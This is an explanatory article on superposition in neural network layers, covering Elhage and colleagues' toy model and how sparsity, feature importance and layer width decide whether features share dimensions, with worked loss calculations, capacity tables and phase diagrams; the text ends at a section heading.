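# When neural networks store features in superposition: the roles of sparsity, importance and available dimensions

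## What does it mean for a network to hold more features than dimensions?

In superposition, a layer of a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. A feature is a property of the input that is useful for the network's task, such as whether a passage is in French or a photograph contains a dog. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations. It offers one explanation for why single units often respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the idea its standard form and demonstrated it in very small networks trained on synthetic data. For large language models it is still a hypothesis, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field.

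### Features, directions and neurons

A layer of a network turns each input into a list of m numbers, called activations, where m is the layer's width. These activations form a vector in an m-dimensional space. Many features correspond to directions in that space, and the further the vector extends along a feature's direction, the more strongly that feature is present. Word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words, are the classic example. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

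Researchers have since found directions in language models for the sentiment of a film review and, in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, for the Golden Gate Bridge. Strengthening the bridge direction made the model write more about the bridge. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists many such cases and some exceptions. The language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week on a circle, which takes two dimensions. For relations that rarely appear in text, such as the one between a company and its chief executive, researchers searched two other models and found no linear direction. Treating each feature as a single direction is therefore a decent approximation for many features but wrong for some.

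The word "feature" has no settled meaning. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four uses of it: a neuron, a direction, an entry in a learned dictionary of directions, and a component of a circuit. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and tentatively preferred a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. It is clearest to use "feature" for the property of the input and to say that the layer represents it with a direction.

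A neuron is a dimension with its own nonlinear function. Some layers apply such a function to each of their m numbers separately, which makes the coordinate axes special, and each axis is then a neuron. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the hidden units of the MLP blocks are neurons in this sense. The residual stream, the running sum that carries information from layer to layer, has dimensions but no neurons, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the neighbouring weights to match without changing what the network computes.

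Two directions are orthogonal when their inner product is zero, so a reading along one picks up nothing of the other. An m-dimensional space can contain at most m mutually orthogonal directions, because nonzero orthogonal vectors are linearly independent. If a linear combination of them equals zero, taking its inner product with any one of the vectors shows that that vector's coefficient is zero. If an m-dimensional layer has m + 1 feature directions, at least two of them are therefore not orthogonal, and a reading along one picks up some of the other.

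The overlap between features can be slight, though, because for any fixed tolerance the number of almost orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, m. A classical result, the Welch bound, limits how small the overlap can be. Among n unit vectors in m dimensions, some pair has an inner product of at least √((n − m) / (m(n − 1))) in absolute value (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*). For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, this bound is about 0.03, which corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees.

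### Two conditions for superposition

Overlap alone is not enough, because a layer can also press features together so badly that nothing can separate them again. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, therefore define superposition by two conditions on a set of features:

1. Each feature's direction has a nonzero inner product with that of at least one other feature in the set.
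2. A single decoder, meaning a function from the layer's activations back to feature values, recovers every feature in the set to within a chosen tolerance.

The measure of recovery is R², the share of a feature's variance that the decoder accounts for. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means the decoder does no better than always guessing the feature's average.

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest example, two features in one dimension. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and the two have opposite directions, w_1 = 1 and w_2 = −1. The layer holds a single number, h = x_1 − x_2. ReLU(h) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second, with no error if at most one of them is active. When both are active, they cancel and the decoder returns zero for each. If each feature is active independently with probability p, the R² for each feature is 1 − p/(1 − p), which is about 0.99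 at p = 0.01.

This example also shows interference, the error that an active feature causes in readings of other features whose directions overlap with its own. When only the first feature is active, reading along the second direction gives −1 instead of the true value, 0. The ReLU removes this error, but a linear decoder cannot, and its best possible R² is 1/2 however rare the features are. Whether features are recoverable therefore depends on the decoder, and a linear probe's failure to find a feature does not prove that the feature is absent.

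Two overlapping features can meet both conditions even in a layer with dimensions to spare, so showing that a layer holds more features than dimensions also requires counting the features. Shi and colleagues divide the number of recoverable features by the number of dimensions, m. This ratio is at most 1 for orthogonal directions, while the opposed pair, read through a ReLU, gives 2.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

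A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. Polysemanticity is something observed in neurons, and superposition is one possible explanation for it. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reports that when GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of a GPT-2 model, the explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them. The rest include neurons with no evident pattern as well as polysemantic ones.

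If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, at least one neuron must respond to more than one feature. The converse fails, and a rotation is enough to see why. Take two neurons and two features, with w_1 = (1, 0) and w_2 = (0, 1), so that each neuron receives exactly one feature. Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees:

w_1 = (0.71, 0.71) and w_2 = (−0.71, 0.71)

The first neuron's input becomes 0.71x_1 − 0.71x_2, and the second's becomes 0.71x_1 + 0.71x_2. Both neurons are now polysemantic, but the inner product of the two directions is still zero, so reading these inputs along w_1 returns x_1 alone. Because the features don't interfere, the first condition fails and nothing is in superposition. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) draw this case next to one in which the directions overlap. Every neuron receives some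 input from each feature in both cases, so listing what each neuron responds to does not distinguish them.

Mixed neurons can also be the natural way to carry out a task. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a small network that learns to multiply x by y, which it can do by combining functions of x + y and x − y. Its neurons look polysemantic to anyone who expects one neuron for x and another for y, although the problem has only two dimensions.

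### The toy model

Nobody has a list of the true features of a trained network, which makes it hard to check what a layer represents. Elhage and colleagues got round this by building a model in which the list exists by construction. Its input x has n coordinates, and each coordinate is a feature. A feature is active with probability p, in which case its value is a random number drawn evenly from between 0 and 1. Otherwise its value is zero. Sparsity means how rarely a feature is active, so a small p is high sparsity. (The original paper uses S for the probability of a zero, which makes p = 1 − S.)

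A matrix W with m rows and n columns, where m is smaller than n, compresses the input to m numbers. The transpose of the same matrix expands them again:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training adjusts W and the bias b to make the output x′ resemble the input, by minimising a weighted squared error over all inputs:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

The weight I_i is the importance of feature i. Some features help with a task far more than others. For example, a detector of floppy ears is very useful to a classifier that has to tell dog breeds apart. In the first experiment, n was 20, m was 5 and I_i was 0.7 to the power i, so an error on the last feature counted about a thousandth as much as an error of the same size on the first.

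The input x stands for an imagined, much larger network with a separate neuron for each feature, and h stands for a real network's narrower layer, which has only m dimensions. Column w_i of W is the direction of feature i. Its length is close to 1 if the model represents the feature and close to 0 if it drops it. The bias can fill in the average value of a dropped feature or, when negative, remove small amounts of interference. The ReLU stands for the nonlinearity that a real network applies when it uses its features.

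Written out for a single feature, the output shows where interference enters:

x′_i = ReLU(|w_i|² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j) x_j + b_i)

The first term is the signal. The sum is the interference from every other active feature, each contributing in proportion to its overlap with feature i. Minimizing the loss means trading off the error from leaving a feature out against the interference from including it.

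This formula depends only on the inner products between directions, so rotating the hidden space doesn't change the output. The individual dimensions of h therefore can't be treated as neurons. The basic model can show which features share a dimension, but studying whether neurons are monosemantic requires adding a nonlinearity to the hidden layer.

The model makes several simplifying assumptions. Its features are independent, whereas in real text "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear together, as Prieto and colleagues note. The experimenter knows the features in advance, and each has exactly one direction. The model only stores values and returns them; it computes nothing new. Elhage and colleagues themselves thought it very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

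Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) still use this set-up in *Emergent phases of superposition*, where they train versions with 10,000 equally important features. They count the represented features with the formula r = (Σ_i |w_i|²)² / Σ_i |w_i|⁴, which equals k when k directions share one length and the rest are zero. Dividing r by m gives the layer's compression, the number of represented features per dimension.

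### Capacity, or the share of a dimension

A count of represented features does not show how the layer divides its dimensions among them. For that, Scherlis and colleagues define the capacity of feature i:

C_i = |w_i|⁴ / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²

The sum runs over all features, including i itself, so the denominator is never smaller than the numerator and C_i lies between 0 and 1. It is the fraction of a dimension that the feature has to itself. A value of 1 means that w_i is orthogonal to every other direction, which gives the feature a dedicated dimension. For a dropped feature the formula would divide zero by zero, and the convention is to set C_i = 0. Elhage and colleagues use the same quantity under the name "feature dimensionality". A few arrangements of unit-length directions show how it behaves:

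| Arrangement | Calculation for each feature | Capacity of each | Sum | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two at right angles in a plane | 1 / (1 + 0) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Two opposite each other on a line (an antipodal pair) | 1 / (1 + 1) | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Three in a plane, 120° apart | 1 / (1 + 1/4 + 1/4) | 2/3 | 2 | 2 |
| Two in a plane, 60° apart | 1 / (1 + 1/4) | 4/5 | 8/5 | 2 |

The pair rotated by 45 degrees belongs in the first row because rotation preserves inner products. In the last row, the two directions overlap unnecessarily and leave part of the plane unused.

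Scherlis and colleagues prove that the feature capacities C_i sum to at most the number of dimensions, so Σ_i C_i ≤ m. The inner products between feature vectors form the matrix G = WᵀW, whose rank is at most m. If each row of G is scaled to unit length, C_i is the square of the i-th entry of row i. The scaled rows all lie in one subspace of at most m dimensions. For any unit vector in that subspace, the squared i-th entry is at most the squared length of the i-th coordinate axis's projection onto the subspace. These squared lengths, summed over all i, equal the dimension of the subspace, which is at most m. Once the capacities add up to m, one feature can gain capacity only if others lose some.

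Capacity describes geometry and does not directly measure accuracy. Each feature in the antipodal pair has a capacity of 1/2, yet a ReLU decoder reads both almost perfectly when they are rare. The capacity matches the linear decoder's score because, when features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, C_i is the squared correlation between x_i and its linear reading, before the bias and the ReLU. The three features at 120 degrees each have a capacity of 2/3, regardless of which are active. If only one is active, a ReLU recovers it exactly. If all three are active with equal strength, their directions sum to zero, so the layer's state is the same as for an empty input and no decoder can tell the two apart. A high capacity also does not show that later layers use the feature.

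When useful features outnumber dimensions, the capacities cannot all be 1. Some features may get a dedicated dimension, some a share of one and some nothing, and in the toy model this depends on how rare and how important they are. This leaves open what exactly determines each feature's share and whether the same rule holds in networks trained on real data. If every neuron in a layer must be monosemantic, a layer of m neurons can represent at most m features. The network then has to drop the rest or represent them elsewhere, and it is not obvious that representing them elsewhere means tighter compression there.

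## Why does sparsity make it worthwhile to share a dimension?

Sharing a dimension lets a layer keep a feature it would otherwise drop, but the features then interfere with each other. Whether sharing lowers the loss depends on how often the features are active and how the model reads them. Sparsity helps only if the readout is nonlinear, so this section starts with a linear model.

### The linear model

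Elhage and colleagues trained a version of their toy model without the ReLU, so that x′ = WᵀWx + b. The bias takes care of each feature's average, which leaves the error in following how the feature varies. If the features are independent and have equal variance, the expected loss is proportional to

Σ_i I_i (1 − |w_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (w_i · w_j)²

The first sum shrinks as the model represents more features. The second sum is interference, which grows as the features' directions overlap. The probability p affects the loss only through the variance, which multiplies the whole expression. Making the features rarer therefore rescales the loss without changing which W minimizes it.

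For two equally important features in one dimension, write a and c for their weights. The expression becomes

(1 − a²)² + (1 − c²)² + 2a²c² = 1 + (1 − a² − c²)²

This loss is never below 1, the value reached by giving the first feature the whole dimension (a = 1, c = 0) and dropping the second. Splitting the dimension evenly, with a = c = 0.71, also gives 1, and the antipodal pair a = 1, c = −1 gives 2. Interference adds at least as much loss as representing the second feature removes.

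*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves this for any number of equally important features. Compared with a model that stores nothing, W lowers the loss in proportion to the sum of 2λ − λ² over the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW. Each term is at most 1, and at most m eigenvalues are nonzero because the layer has m dimensions, so the sum is at most m. Using m orthogonal directions already reaches that maximum. The limit also holds for a decoder with separate weights. Shi and colleagues show that any linear readout of n such features from m dimensions loses at least the variance of n − m of them.

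When features are equally important, overlap can therefore at best match orthogonal storage. When importance varies, the linear model keeps the m most important features and drops the rest, much as principal component analysis keeps the directions of greatest variance. Elhage and colleagues' linear model did this regardless of sparsity.

### Two features in one dimension

A ReLU readout of the same antipodal pair of on/off features, W = [1, −1], is wrong only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². Both then read as 0, giving a squared error of 1 each, so the expected squared error from sharing the dimension is 2p².

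The alternative to sharing is to use the dimension only for x_1 and always output 0 for x_2. This fails whenever x_2 is active, so its expected error is p. Sharing has an expected error of 2p², which is lower when p is below 1/2. At p = 0.1, the expected error is 0.02 with sharing and 0.1 without it. At p = 0.01, it is fifty times as large without sharing.

Shi and colleagues point out that this comparison slightly understates how well dropping can do, because the bias could output the dropped feature's average instead of 0. The loss from dropping then falls to p(1 − p), and the crossing point moves to p = 1/3. The threshold also depends on what values the features take. If active values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in Elhage and colleagues' experiments, dropping gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4 and sharing with no bias gives p²/3, which are equal at p = 4/7. The threshold therefore varies,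 but in each version the loss from dropping a rare feature is roughly proportional to p, while the loss from sharing is proportional to p².

The ReLU is essential, because the best linear readout of the same pair explains only half of each feature's variance, however sparse the features are. If each feature has variance v, then h = x_1 − x_2 has variance 2v and covariance v with x_1. The squared correlation between h and x_1 is therefore v² / (v × 2v) = 1/2, which doesn't depend on p. The unexplained variance of the two features adds up to p(1 − p), the same squared error as dropping one feature and guessing its average.

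| p | Drop one, output 0 | Drop one, output its average | Share, best linear readout | Share, ReLU readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0002 |

With a linear readout, x_1 disturbs the reading of x_2 every time x_1 is active. Sparsity makes these disturbances rarer, but it makes x_2 rarer at the same rate, so sharing a dimension gains no advantage over dropping x_2. The ReLU removes the disturbance when only one feature is active. The remaining errors occur only when both features are active at once, and as sparsity increases, this becomes rare much faster than either feature does.

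When features are active most of the time, a third arrangement can be best. In a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature model exactly, without a bias. If both features are important and sparsity is low, the best weights are nearly equal, at about 0.71 each. The layer then stores the sum of the two features, and the readout returns their average for both. This average is a decent estimate of each feature but doesn't distinguish between them.

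The contrast between p and p² also holds in much larger models. With 10,000 features, Guo and colleagues found that the loss grew about linearly with the number of active features when the model dropped most features, and about quadratically when it represented them all.

### Why inputs with one active feature matter most

With n features, it helps to sort the inputs by how many features are active. If every feature is active with the same probability p, the loss becomes

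L = (1 − p)ⁿ L_0 + p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ L_1 + p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻² L_2 + … + pⁿ L_n

Here L_k is the loss on inputs with exactly k active features, summed over every choice of those k features. L_0 is the loss when no feature is active and the correct output is zero, so it only penalises positive biases. Each later term has one more factor of p than the term before it, so L_1 comes to dominate as p falls.

If the active feature has the value 1, L_1 is

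Σ_i I_i (1 − ReLU(|w_i|² + b_i))² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(w_i · w_j + b_j)²

This loss has the same two parts as the linear loss, except that the interference now passes through a ReLU. If the biases are zero and only one feature is active, the ReLU sets negative interference to zero, as in the antipodal pair, so interference adds to the loss only when the inner product is positive.

The number of features affects how small p must be for L_1 to dominate. With 20 features and p = 0.01, about 91% of the inputs that contain any active feature contain exactly one. With 400 features and the same p, about 91% of all inputs contain two or more. The argument can still hold in the larger model if each feature overlaps with only a few others. In an antipodal pair, a feature is misread only if its own partner is active, however many other features are active in perpendicular directions. Elhage and colleagues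 observed that their trained models often had this kind of structure, so L_1 matters more than one would expect from counting active features.

A classical result in geometry is that at most 2m directions in m dimensions can have no positive inner products with one another. Placing two opposite directions along each of m perpendicular axes reaches this maximum. If a layer represents more than 2m features, some of them must overlap positively, so not all of the interference is harmless.

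A negative bias can then remove the resulting interference. Neubauer and Assis studied a model with six on/off features in two dimensions, for which the best solution at high sparsity is a regular hexagon. Each direction has length √2 and each bias is −1. When one feature is active, its own reading is 2 − 1 = 1, which is correct. The directions of its two neighbours, 60 degrees away, each have an inner product of 1 with its direction, and the bias reduces their readings to 0. The other three features get negative values, which the ReLU sets to 0. The model therefore reads all six features without error, provided that only one is active.

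The scheme fails when two features are active at once. If they are 120 degrees apart, each reads as 0, and the inactive feature between them reads as 1. All three readings are wrong, whereas a model that dropped the two active features would make only two errors. The bias also works less well when features take intermediate values. In this hexagon, a lone active feature with value x reads as ReLU(2x − 1), so a value of 0.5 reads as 0. Negative biases allow more overlap, but they weaken the signal along with the interference.

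Other nonlinearities can also suppress small readings. Cubing, for example, turns a reading of 0.1 into 0.001 and leaves a reading of 1 unchanged. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner analysed readouts that raise each value to an odd power q, for features whose values are symmetric around zero. Orthogonal storage lowers the loss by an amount of order pm. If the features are numerous and rare enough, the best overlapping arrangement lowers it by an amount of order pm^q. With a cubic readout and ten dimensions, these reductions are 10p and 1,000p, ignoring constant factors. The proof relies on an intricate set of directions built with finite-field algebra, and they think training is unlikely to find anything like it.

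The activation function also matters in trained models. When Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replicated the toy-model results, it considerably affected the sparsity at which features began to share dimensions.

### What trained models do as features become rarer

The calculations above compare arrangements chosen by hand. Training might have settled on something else, but in the smallest experiments it behaved much as they predict. Elhage and colleagues trained models with five features of unequal importance in two dimensions:

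- When every feature was active on every input, the model gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three.
- At p = 0.2, it represented four features as two antipodal pairs and dropped the least important one.
- At p = 0.1, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

The experiment with 20 features of declining importance in five dimensions showed the same pattern. With dense features, the ReLU model matched the linear one. It represented the top five features orthogonally and used the biases to output the averages of the other fifteen. As p fell, superposition appeared first among the less important features, mostly in antipodal pairs, while the most important ones kept their dedicated dimensions. At high sparsity, every feature was in superposition, and positive interference and negative biases appeared together. The results for a model with 80 features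 in 20 dimensions looked like a scaled-up version of these.

Sparsity alone does not produce superposition. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a 2026 replication, included a control in which the model had as many dimensions as features. Every feature had a dedicated dimension, and the loss was close to zero, at all seven levels of sparsity. When the model had twice as many features as dimensions, 74% of the features were in superposition even though each was active 70% of the time.

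To separate sparsity from importance, Elhage and colleagues also trained models with 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions. They estimated the number of represented features from the sum of the squared lengths, Σ_i |w_i|². Dividing 30 by this sum gives the number of dimensions per represented feature.

As features became rarer, the number of dimensions per feature stayed near 1 and then near 1/2 over wide ranges of sparsity, rather than declining smoothly. At the first plateau the model represents about 30 features, and at the second about 60, in antipodal pairs. A likely reason for the second plateau is that 60 is the largest number of directions in 30 dimensions that can avoid positive overlaps. Adding a 61st feature means accepting positive interference on inputs with only one active feature, or using negative biases that weaken the signal. The extra feature becomes worthwhile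 only when the features are rarer still.

### Antipodal pairs, triangles and pentagons

The average hides a finer pattern. When Elhage and colleagues plotted the capacity of each feature separately, the values clustered at a handful of fractions, each of which belonged to a particular geometric shape:

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each feature | Positive overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
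| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | No |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | No |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | No |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | Yes |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45°) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | Yes |

Dropped features formed another cluster at 0. There was no cluster at 1, even though the average has a plateau there. When equally important features are dense, aligning the model's 30 dimensions with 30 particular features works no better than using them to represent mixtures of features. In the linear example, a = c = 0.71 tied with a = 1, c = 0 for the same reason.

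The one-active loss explains why such regular shapes appear. Suppose that the biases are zero, all features are equally important, and a fixed number of them have directions of length 1 while the rest have length 0. The first part of L_1 is then constant, so minimising L_1 means minimising the sum of the squared positive inner products, which amounts to spreading points out over a sphere. This resembles the Thomson problem of finding how electrons that repel one another would arrange themselves on a sphere, and several of the shapes in the table are known solutions to it.

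A 30-dimensional layer can contain shapes from two and three dimensions because it divides its space into perpendicular blocks, each with its own shape. Features in different blocks don't interfere. Five features in three dimensions, for example, can form a triangle in a plane and an antipodal pair on the axis perpendicular to it. The three features in the triangle have a capacity of 2/3 each and the two in the pair have 1/2 each, which add up to 3. Elhage and colleagues saw points at 2/3 and 1/2 rather than five points at 3/5. Small blocks also limit how many features can interfere with one another when several are active at once.

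Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) give stronger support for this in *Spectral Superposition*. They trained 3,200 toy models with 1,024 equally important features, varying the width from 16 to 512 and the probability p from 1 down to 0.01. In nearly all of them the capacities added up to approximately m, so the models used nearly all the available space. They also proved that if the capacities add up to exactly m, the features must split into mutually perpendicular groups, and each group must spread its squared length evenly over the dimensions it occupies. All the shapes in the table meet this condition, but so do many less regular arrangements. The theorem therefore narrows down the possible shapes, but it determines a single shape only when a group has exactly one more feature than it has dimensions.

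The neat shapes can also break down at very high sparsity. When *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* tested 160 features in 20 dimensions at p = 0.01, every feature had a capacity of about 0.08. Counting features below 0.1 as dropped would suggest that the model represented nothing. But the directions were long, with an average squared length of 1.4, and the reconstruction loss was low, because the model spread its features diffusely over the whole space. Their capacities add up to only about 13 of the 20 dimensions, so the theorem about full use of capacity doesn't apply.

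Training does not always find the best shape. In Neubauer and Assis's six-feature model, one feature was always active and each of the others was active with probability p. The hexagon was best at p = 0.036 and below, a lopsided pentagon at 0.062, and four-sided shapes at 0.189. This matches the expected trend that more features fit when they are rarer. But models that started from random weights seldom reached the hexagon and often got stuck with one or more features permanently dropped. A trained model may therefore lack a feature that it would do better to represent.

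The regular shapes also depend on all features being equally rare. Elhage and colleagues started from a pentagon of five equally important features at p = 0.05 and changed how often one of them was active. The others moved away from that feature when it became more frequent and closer when it became rarer. Once it was about 2.5 times as rare as the rest, the best arrangement was two antipodal pairs of the other four, with the rare feature left out. In the earlier results, sparsity helped features get stored because they all became rarer together, so the chance of two being active at once fell faster than the benefit of storing each one. If only one feature becomes rarer, the benefit of storing it shrinks, but its neighbours are active as often as before and interfere with it just as much.

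Several outside researchers, including members of OpenAI's alignment team, reproduced the main toy-model results from a description alone, so the shapes are not a bug in one group's code. But the replications are little evidence that the shapes occur in real networks, where features differ in frequency and importance and often appear together. Elhage and colleagues wrote that the geometry seemed in some ways "too elegant to be true" and that there was a good chance it was partly peculiar to their model. They expected superposition to carry over to real networks, but were much less certain that the geometry would.

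## How does importance decide which features get their own dimension?

Storing a minor feature in the same dimension as an important one risks errors in reading the important one. The two-feature example shows when keeping the minor feature is worth that risk.

### Two features of unequal importance

Take two on/off features in one dimension, as before, but give the first an importance of 1 and the second an importance of I, with I below 1. If the model drops one of them, it should drop the second, and always outputting 0 for that feature costs I·p. An antipodal pair misreads both features when both are active, which costs (1 + I)p². Sharing is therefore better when

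p < I / (1 + I)

At equal importance the threshold is 1/2. It falls to 1/3 at I = 0.5 and to 1/11 at I = 0.1, because the benefit of keeping the second feature shrinks while the risk to the first stays the same. As with equal importance, the threshold also depends on assumptions about the bias and the active values. If the bias outputs the dropped feature's average, the threshold is I/(1 + 2I). If active values are also spread evenly between 0 and 1, it is 4I/(2 + 5I).

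When I is above 1, the first feature is the one to drop, and sharing wins if p is below 1/(1 + I). For a fixed p, these two conditions give the range of I in which the second feature shares the dimension:

| p | Model drops the second feature | The two features share | Second feature has the dimension to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | I below 1 | never | I above 1 |
| 0.2 | I below 0.25 | I from 0.25 to 4 | I above 4 |
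| 0.01 | I below 0.01 | I from 0.01 to 99 | I above 99 |

Features therefore share dimensions only if they are rare and don't differ too much in importance. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) describes the same tendency in larger toy models.

Elhage and colleagues mapped these outcomes in a phase diagram, like the charts that show when a substance is solid, liquid or gas. They varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and p from 1 to 0.01. At each point they trained ten models with a ReLU, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They also drew an analytic version by calculating the losses of the candidates W = [1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, −1] and marking the one with the lowest loss.

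In both diagrams, the second feature is either dropped, shares a dimension, or gets its own, and the changes between these outcomes are abrupt. The loss of each candidate solution varies smoothly with p and I, but the best candidate changes where the two lowest losses cross. At that point the weights jump, while the lowest achievable loss only changes slope. Physicists call this a first-order transition.

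The three candidates leave out the "confused feature" regime from McGrath's exact solution, in which the layer stores the sum of the two features. For on/off features, the loss in this regime is (1 + I)p(1 − p)/2. Without a bias, this is lower than the loss from either sharing the dimension or dropping the second feature when p is above both 1/3 and (1 − I)/(1 + I), so the features must be common and similarly important. With a bias, storing the sum is no better than dropping the second feature when I is at most 1, because outputting the dropped feature's average gives a loss of I·p(1 − p).

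McGrath's solution also explains why the trained diagram looks blurry where its three regions meet. The best weights can differ from the candidates' simple values, and in places they change smoothly with sparsity. Some combinations of sparsity and importance also have two local minima, and the better one can be much harder for training to reach, so a trained diagram can differ from a map of the true optimum.

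### Several features competing for several dimensions

The same comparison explains why superposition began among the less important features in the experiment with 20 features and five dimensions. If features can share a dimension only as antipodal pairs, adding a dropped feature of importance J to a dimension that already represents a feature of importance H lowers the loss by J·p and raises it by (H + J)p². The loss falls overall when p is below J/(H + J), so the best dimension to share is the one whose current feature is least important.

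In that experiment, each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. The sixth feature should therefore start sharing a dimension with the fifth once p falls below about 0.41, and the seventh with the fourth below about 0.26. The most important feature should share its dimension, with the tenth, only below about 0.04. These figures are rough because they assume that features are either on or off and that the output for dropped features is 0, but the order matches what Elhage and colleagues saw.

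In this estimate, the total loss from sharing is p² times the summed importance of all the paired features, so it depends on which features share a dimension but not on how they are paired.

Elhage and colleagues also drew phase diagrams for three features in two dimensions, with importances of 1, 1 and I. Their analytic version compares four candidates, whose losses for on/off features are easy to write down:

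| Arrangement | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Drop the third feature | I·p |
| Drop one of the other two | p |
| Pair the third feature with one of the others | (1 + I)p² |
| Pair the other two and give the third its own dimension | 2p² |

Among these candidates, the third feature gets its own dimension as soon as its importance I exceeds 1, however rare the features are. With only one dimension and p = 0.01, it had to be 99 times as important as the other feature to get that dimension to itself. The threshold is lower here because the two less important features can share the second dimension with each other. *toy models of superposition simplified by hand* works through this arrangement, which puts the important feature on one axis and the other two at opposite ends of the second axis.

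Elhage and colleagues left out a fifth candidate, in which all three features share the plane. For on/off features without a bias, a regular triangle has a loss of (2 + I)p²(1 + p)/2. At p = 0.2, this is lower than the loss of the other four candidates when I is between 0.5 and about 1.33. The upper end of that range rises to 2 as p approaches zero. The analytic diagram therefore makes the change from sharing to a dedicated dimension look simpler than it is.

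### Importance and frequency

How often a feature is active also affects how much the loss increases when the model drops it. If an on/off feature i has importance I_i and is active with probability p_i, dropping it increases the loss by I_i p_i. Guo and colleagues tested the effect of frequency using features of equal importance whose frequencies fell off as a power law. The more frequent features were more likely to be represented and took up more of the space.

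Frequency and importance are not interchangeable when features share, though. An antipodal pair costs (I_1 + I_2)p_1p_2, which is less than the cost of dropping the second feature when

p_1 < I_2 / (I_1 + I_2)

The second feature's own frequency cancels out because, if it is rarer, storing it helps less often but it also collides with the first feature less often. Whether sharing is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the feature already in the dimension is active. If that feature is important, sharing adds little to the loss when it is rare but much more when it is frequent.

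Jain (2024), in *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, trained models with five features in two dimensions, using eight random seeds for each condition. When the most important features were also the most frequent, they got their own dimensions. When they were the rarest, no feature got its own dimension, and every represented feature was in superposition. In a version with 80 features in 20 dimensions, the sum of the squared lengths of the feature vectors, a rough count of represented features, reached about 25 in the first condition and 44 in the second.

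Jain also found that when all features were equally important, the models dropped the most frequent ones, which seems to contradict Guo and colleagues. A likely reason they were dropped is that a feature active on most inputs needs a whole dimension, which two rarer features could share.

For example, suppose a network has one dimension for three equally important features, one with p = 0.9 and two with p = 0.3, whose active values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Giving the dimension to the frequent feature leaves a loss of 0.155 from the other two. Letting the two rarer features share it leaves a total loss of about 0.128, most of it from the dropped frequent feature. Guo and colleagues studied much rarer features, with an average of about 50 out of 10,000 active at a time, so they would not have seen this effect.

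### Capacity as a budget

Comparing hand-picked arrangements becomes impractical with more than a few features. Scherlis and colleagues instead treat capacity as a budget of m dimensions that the model divides among its features. Let L(C_1, …, C_n) be the lowest loss that any W with those capacities can reach. The problem is then to

minimise L(C_1, …, C_n) subject to Σ_i C_i = m and 0 ≤ C_i ≤ 1

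This assumes that extra capacity never increases the loss, so the best solution uses all the available capacity. The capacities in Ivanov and colleagues' trained models nearly always added up to about m, which is consistent with that. It also assumes that every way of dividing the available capacity among features is geometrically possible, which Scherlis and colleagues prove.

The marginal return of feature i is −∂L/∂C_i, the rate at which the loss falls as that feature gains capacity. Suppose that two features both have capacities strictly between 0 and 1 but different marginal returns. Moving a little capacity from the feature with the lower return to the one with the higher return would reduce the loss, so the division can't have been optimal. At the optimum, all features that share dimensions must therefore have the same marginal return, μ:

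- If C_i = 0, the marginal return is at most μ. The feature has no capacity left to give up.
- If 0 < C_i < 1, the marginal return equals μ.
- If C_i = 1, the marginal return is at least μ. The feature can't use any more capacity.

μ is a Lagrange multiplier, and the requirement that the capacities add up to m determines its value. The rule explains why so many features end up with a capacity of exactly 0 or 1. Even the last bit of capacity given to a very important feature can reduce the loss by more than it would elsewhere. If a feature is very unimportant, even its first bit of capacity may reduce the loss more when given to another feature.

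Equal marginal returns do not guarantee a minimum, because it also matters whether returns diminish or increase. Suppose two identical features compete for one dimension, and C is the share a feature receives. Giving the whole dimension to one feature reduces the loss by 1. An even split reduces it by 1.41 if each feature contributes √C, but by only 0.5 if each contributes C². With increasing returns, the feature with the larger share gains more from any further increase, so the best solution gives one feature the whole dimension. If every feature has increasing returns, the model gives m features a dimension each and drops the rest.

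### The quadratic model

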